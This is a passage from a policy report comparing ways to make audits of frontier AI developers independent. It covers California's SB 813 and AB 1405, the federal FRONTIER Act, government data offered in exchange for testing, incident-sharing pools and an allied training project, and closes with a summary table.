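On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, creates a voluntary status for independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate auditors that show enough expertise and independence, and it can suspend or remove them. The developer chooses the IVO and may pay it at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The law doesn't require any developer to have an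 audit.

AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From 2029, anyone selling audits of whether an AI company's controls comply with state law must first register with the agency. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors can't review their own earlier work, and can't assign an audit to anyone who was responsible for its subject at the developer in the past 12 months.

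The legislative summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that earlier versions of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for a year after the audit. The final version bars them only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes for a job at a developer can apply as soon as the audit is over.

California has adopted the kind of safeguards that Gujarat had before its reform. An IVO can't take a bonus for a favourable result, but it can still lose next year's contract over an unfavourable one. It must send the state a yearly report on its methods and funding, but the report needn't include its findings about any developer.

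The main reward SB 813 offers developers is in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could use a good audit to argue that it took care, but a claimant could use the same audit to show that the developer knew about a problem and ignored it. A developer that expects bad findings may therefore avoid an audit or look for a less thorough auditor.

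At a hearing on an earlier version of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, Citizen Portal reports. An official registry could make a poor auditor look respectable. But the state can develop better standards as auditors gain experience, and AB 1405 lets it investigate auditors and remove them from the registry.

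On 18 September, Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before the law's deadline. The agency also had until 16 November 2026 to recommend whether IVOs should work inside frontier developers and whether companies should have to report every loss of control over a model. Such a reporting requirement could have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which SB 53 probably didn't cover.

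### Making audits compulsory

NPR reported in the autumn of 2026 that no law required developers to have third-party evaluations, though Illinois' audit law, SB 315, may be an exception. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require them nationally. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that members of both parties introduced it on 23 July. Depending on their size, the bill would require developers to publish information about their models, assess and manage catastrophic risks, report incidents and undergo independent audits.

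Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, explains that the government would license competing verifiers and could revoke a licence if a verifier's work was poor. Developers and verifiers would have to meet the same standard, "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". Even Fathom thinks the bill needs more ways for the government to make a company fix a problem before a catastrophe is imminent.

OpenAI supports a bill that would make audits compulsory, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A large developer may be willing to accept a rule that also binds its rivals, because complying won't make it fall behind them. It can also afford an audit more easily than a small developer can. An audit that costs $2 million is 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, and 20% for one that earns $10 million. The bill's tiers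 by size should reduce this burden on small companies, although a small company can also build a dangerous model.

Another risk is that the bill's uniform national standards would replace stronger state laws. Developers would gain a single set of rules, but if the federal audits were weak, California might have less power to make up for them.

### Outside assessors for Executive Order 14409

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the order's secret threshold and decides which models reach it, and that no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. NIST would publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models.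 Government agencies would still make the final decision.

These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts, so the extra cost should be modest. Their contracts restrict work for others, so they don't depend on developers' money, but they do depend on the Pentagon, which buys frontier models and has excluded Anthropic's. They may be well placed to find a technical error in the benchmark but less willing to report that officials treated a company unfairly. The published criteria would help more with favouritism, because a rejected company could compare itself with the ones that were accepted.

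### Trading government data for access

Governments also have something to offer AI developers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Data Crunch* (2026) argues that the leading developers have already used much of the easily accessible public data. Much of the most valuable remaining data is private, badly organised or otherwise hard to obtain, and lawsuits have made it riskier to use copyrighted material without a licence. The shortage is hard to measure reliably because developers disclose little about how much data they use and how much of it is synthetic.

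The US government holds a lot of data that could help, such as scientific measurements, court records and the results of research it has funded. Some of it is already public but hard for computers to read. The Foundation proposes a US Data Accelerator, through which the government and private partners would open more federal data and prepare it for training AI. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* also argues for giving developers more federal datasets, partly because this could increase competition.

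The government could offer this data only to developers that accept testing. To get a large archive of experimental results, for example, a developer might have to let an accredited auditor see its training records and reward logs. In Verrecchia's model, a reward for disclosing leads as many firms to disclose as an equally large penalty for withholding, and the government could offer this deal without any new power to punish developers.

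Offering government data in return for developers' cooperation would work only with data that developers can't get otherwise. An agency can't credibly withhold something that is already on its website, though it could charge for a cleaned and organised version, or ask for testing in return. Once a developer has trained a model on an archive, the government can't take the archive back. A regular supply of new data gives the government more influence, because it can stop the supply if the developer stops cooperating.

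The government might be reluctant to deny federal data to a developer that hasn't met its conditions. The Foundation wants to open that data so that American AI advances faster. An official with the same aim would not want to deny it to a leading American developer, and the developer would know that. The threat to withhold data would be more credible if a law set the conditions and an independent body decided whether a developer had met them.

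Privacy concerns rule out some of the most useful records. People have to give the government information about their income, and patients rarely expect a company to train a chatbot on their medical history. A model can memorise unusual details, so removing names may not be enough to protect people's privacy. The government could let developers train small, specialised models on these records inside a protected system, but it would be safer to leave them out of a general chatbot's training data.

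The government could also favour some developers over others. The White House shared its testing framework only with participating companies, and it could hand out valuable data in the same way. To prevent this, the government could publish the terms and offer the same data to every developer that meets them. Smaller developers with less capable models could take a simpler test. Without these measures, the companies that can already afford the most data and the most thorough audits would get even further ahead.

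More data can also make a model more dangerous. Unpublished research on viruses might help a developer build a better medical model, but it might also help a user of that model make a weapon. Testers should therefore review such a dataset before anyone trains on it.

The government should also keep some of the data for tests. A laboratory with 10,000 unpublished results could release 9,000 and use the other 1,000 to check whether a model can predict results that were not in its training data. NIST already has a programme for this kind of test. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, developers can voluntarily submit models to a closed environment, where NIST tests them on data that was not available during training. This gives the developer a more believable score while keeping NIST's questions private.

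### Pooling reports of incidents

Developers also hold information that other developers need. Suppose each of six companies has an independent 20% chance of noticing a certain flaw in its models. Each will probably miss it working alone, but if they share what they find, the chance that all of them hear about it is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%.

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed to share some safety information. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, this covers weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to break into them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use the information only to make AI safer. The Forum says the first year brought "concrete safety and security improvements" but doesn't describe any of them.

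Antitrust law limits how far AI developers can cooperate. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that American authorities might object if competitors restrict output, divide up a market, fix prices or share sensitive business information. Warning competitors that agents can leave messages in a software store seems fairly safe legally, but agreeing to delay everyone's next model until the problem is fixed is much riskier because it restricts output, even if it would prevent an accident. Felstead notes that the mere possibility of a case can discourage companies from cooperating, and recommends clearer guidance and legal protection for cooperation on safety.

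A government body could avoid some of this by collecting reports from each developer and warning the others without naming the company. The developers would not need to agree on anything among themselves. But the Forum argues that companies will share less if a voluntary report can trigger legal duties or penalties. It would keep the reporting of near misses voluntary and require reports only of clearly defined incidents.

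The Forum has an interest in a narrow definition because it represents the companies that would have to report. Its concern is still reasonable, since an engineer may describe a near miss more frankly to a colleague at another company than to a prosecutor. A legislature could exempt developers from fines for near misses they report promptly, but still punish them for hiding near misses or harming someone. Without a duty to report, companies would decide which of their failures the government hears about.

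Sharing news of dangerous abilities can also lead developers to take more risks, as teams in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues sometimes do when they learn how capable their rivals are. A pool could reduce this effect by describing the danger and the defence without revealing how well a particular company's model performs.

### A project shared with allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies eventually train frontier models together with companies, in shared and heavily guarded facilities. They would start with a pilot project, gradually invest more, and then bring in the remaining private projects. Belfield thinks the institutions he describes could take years or decades to build.

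The main incentive would be access to advanced AI chips. At home, a government could let only developers that accept oversight acquire enough chips to train a frontier model. Abroad, countries could import the chips only if an international agency had certified their rules. A developer that refused oversight would then lose its place at the frontier, a far greater loss than a fine or a dataset.

Belfield expected frontier training to become so expensive that only the richest companies and states could afford it. Private investors have kept paying so far, so companies may see little reason to join the plan. He acknowledges that the plan would make less sense if developers learned to train powerful models with fewer chips or across many scattered sites.

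A shared project would let the participating governments see training data as it came in, without having to ask for it. Strong security could make theft harder, though a single project would be a very attractive target. But the governments would own part of the model they were supposed to judge. The worry about CAISI, which tests models that other parts of the government want to use, would apply even more strongly here. With the leading companies inside one project, fewer rivals would be left to point out its mistakes. Belfield's international agency could inspect the project, if its members were willing to let outsiders criticise something they had paid for.

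### Choice, money and refusal

The table compares the arrangements. Where a proposal leaves something open, the entry gives the most likely answer or says that it is undecided.

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor? | Who pays? | What data is opened? | Who publishes? | What does refusal cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Member developers, through fees | Whatever its standards require | Undecided | An independent seal of approval |
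| Assurance levels | The developer, under rules against shopping for a lenient auditor | Usually the developer | More at each level, including training processes | The auditor and the developer, with secrets removed | Contracts or insurance, if buyers and insurers ask for a level |
| Licensed private regulators | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Whatever the regulator requires | Depends on the licence | Breaking the law in Hadfield's version, a lost advantage in Fathom's |
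| SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer | The developer | Whatever it agrees with the auditor | Mainly the developer, if it wants to | A possible defence in court |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably the developer, from a licensed list | Probably the developer | Information about models, risks and incidents | The developer publishes some of it | Breaking federal law, if the bill passes |
| Outside assessors for the executive order | The Pentagon | Taxpayers | The model, for up to 30 days | NIST publishes the criteria, but the benchmark stays secret | Nothing officially |
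| Government data for testing | The government or a clearinghouse | Depends on the deal | Government datasets, and the developer's training records | Depends on the deal | The dataset |
| Incident pool | Nobody, as there is no audit | Members | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous abilities | Nobody routinely | Other companies' warnings |
| Allied project | The governments, perhaps with an international agency | Governments and companies | Probably everything used in training | The governments | Access to advanced chips |

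The two American proposals that would stop developers from choosing their own auditors, the clearinghouse and the outside assessors, are voluntary. The FRONTIER Act would make audits compulsory but would probably let developers choose the auditor. Congress could combine the two approaches by requiring audits and having a clearinghouse assign and pay the auditors. Developers could then no longer refuse an audit or, as Gujarat's factories did, pick a lenient auditor.
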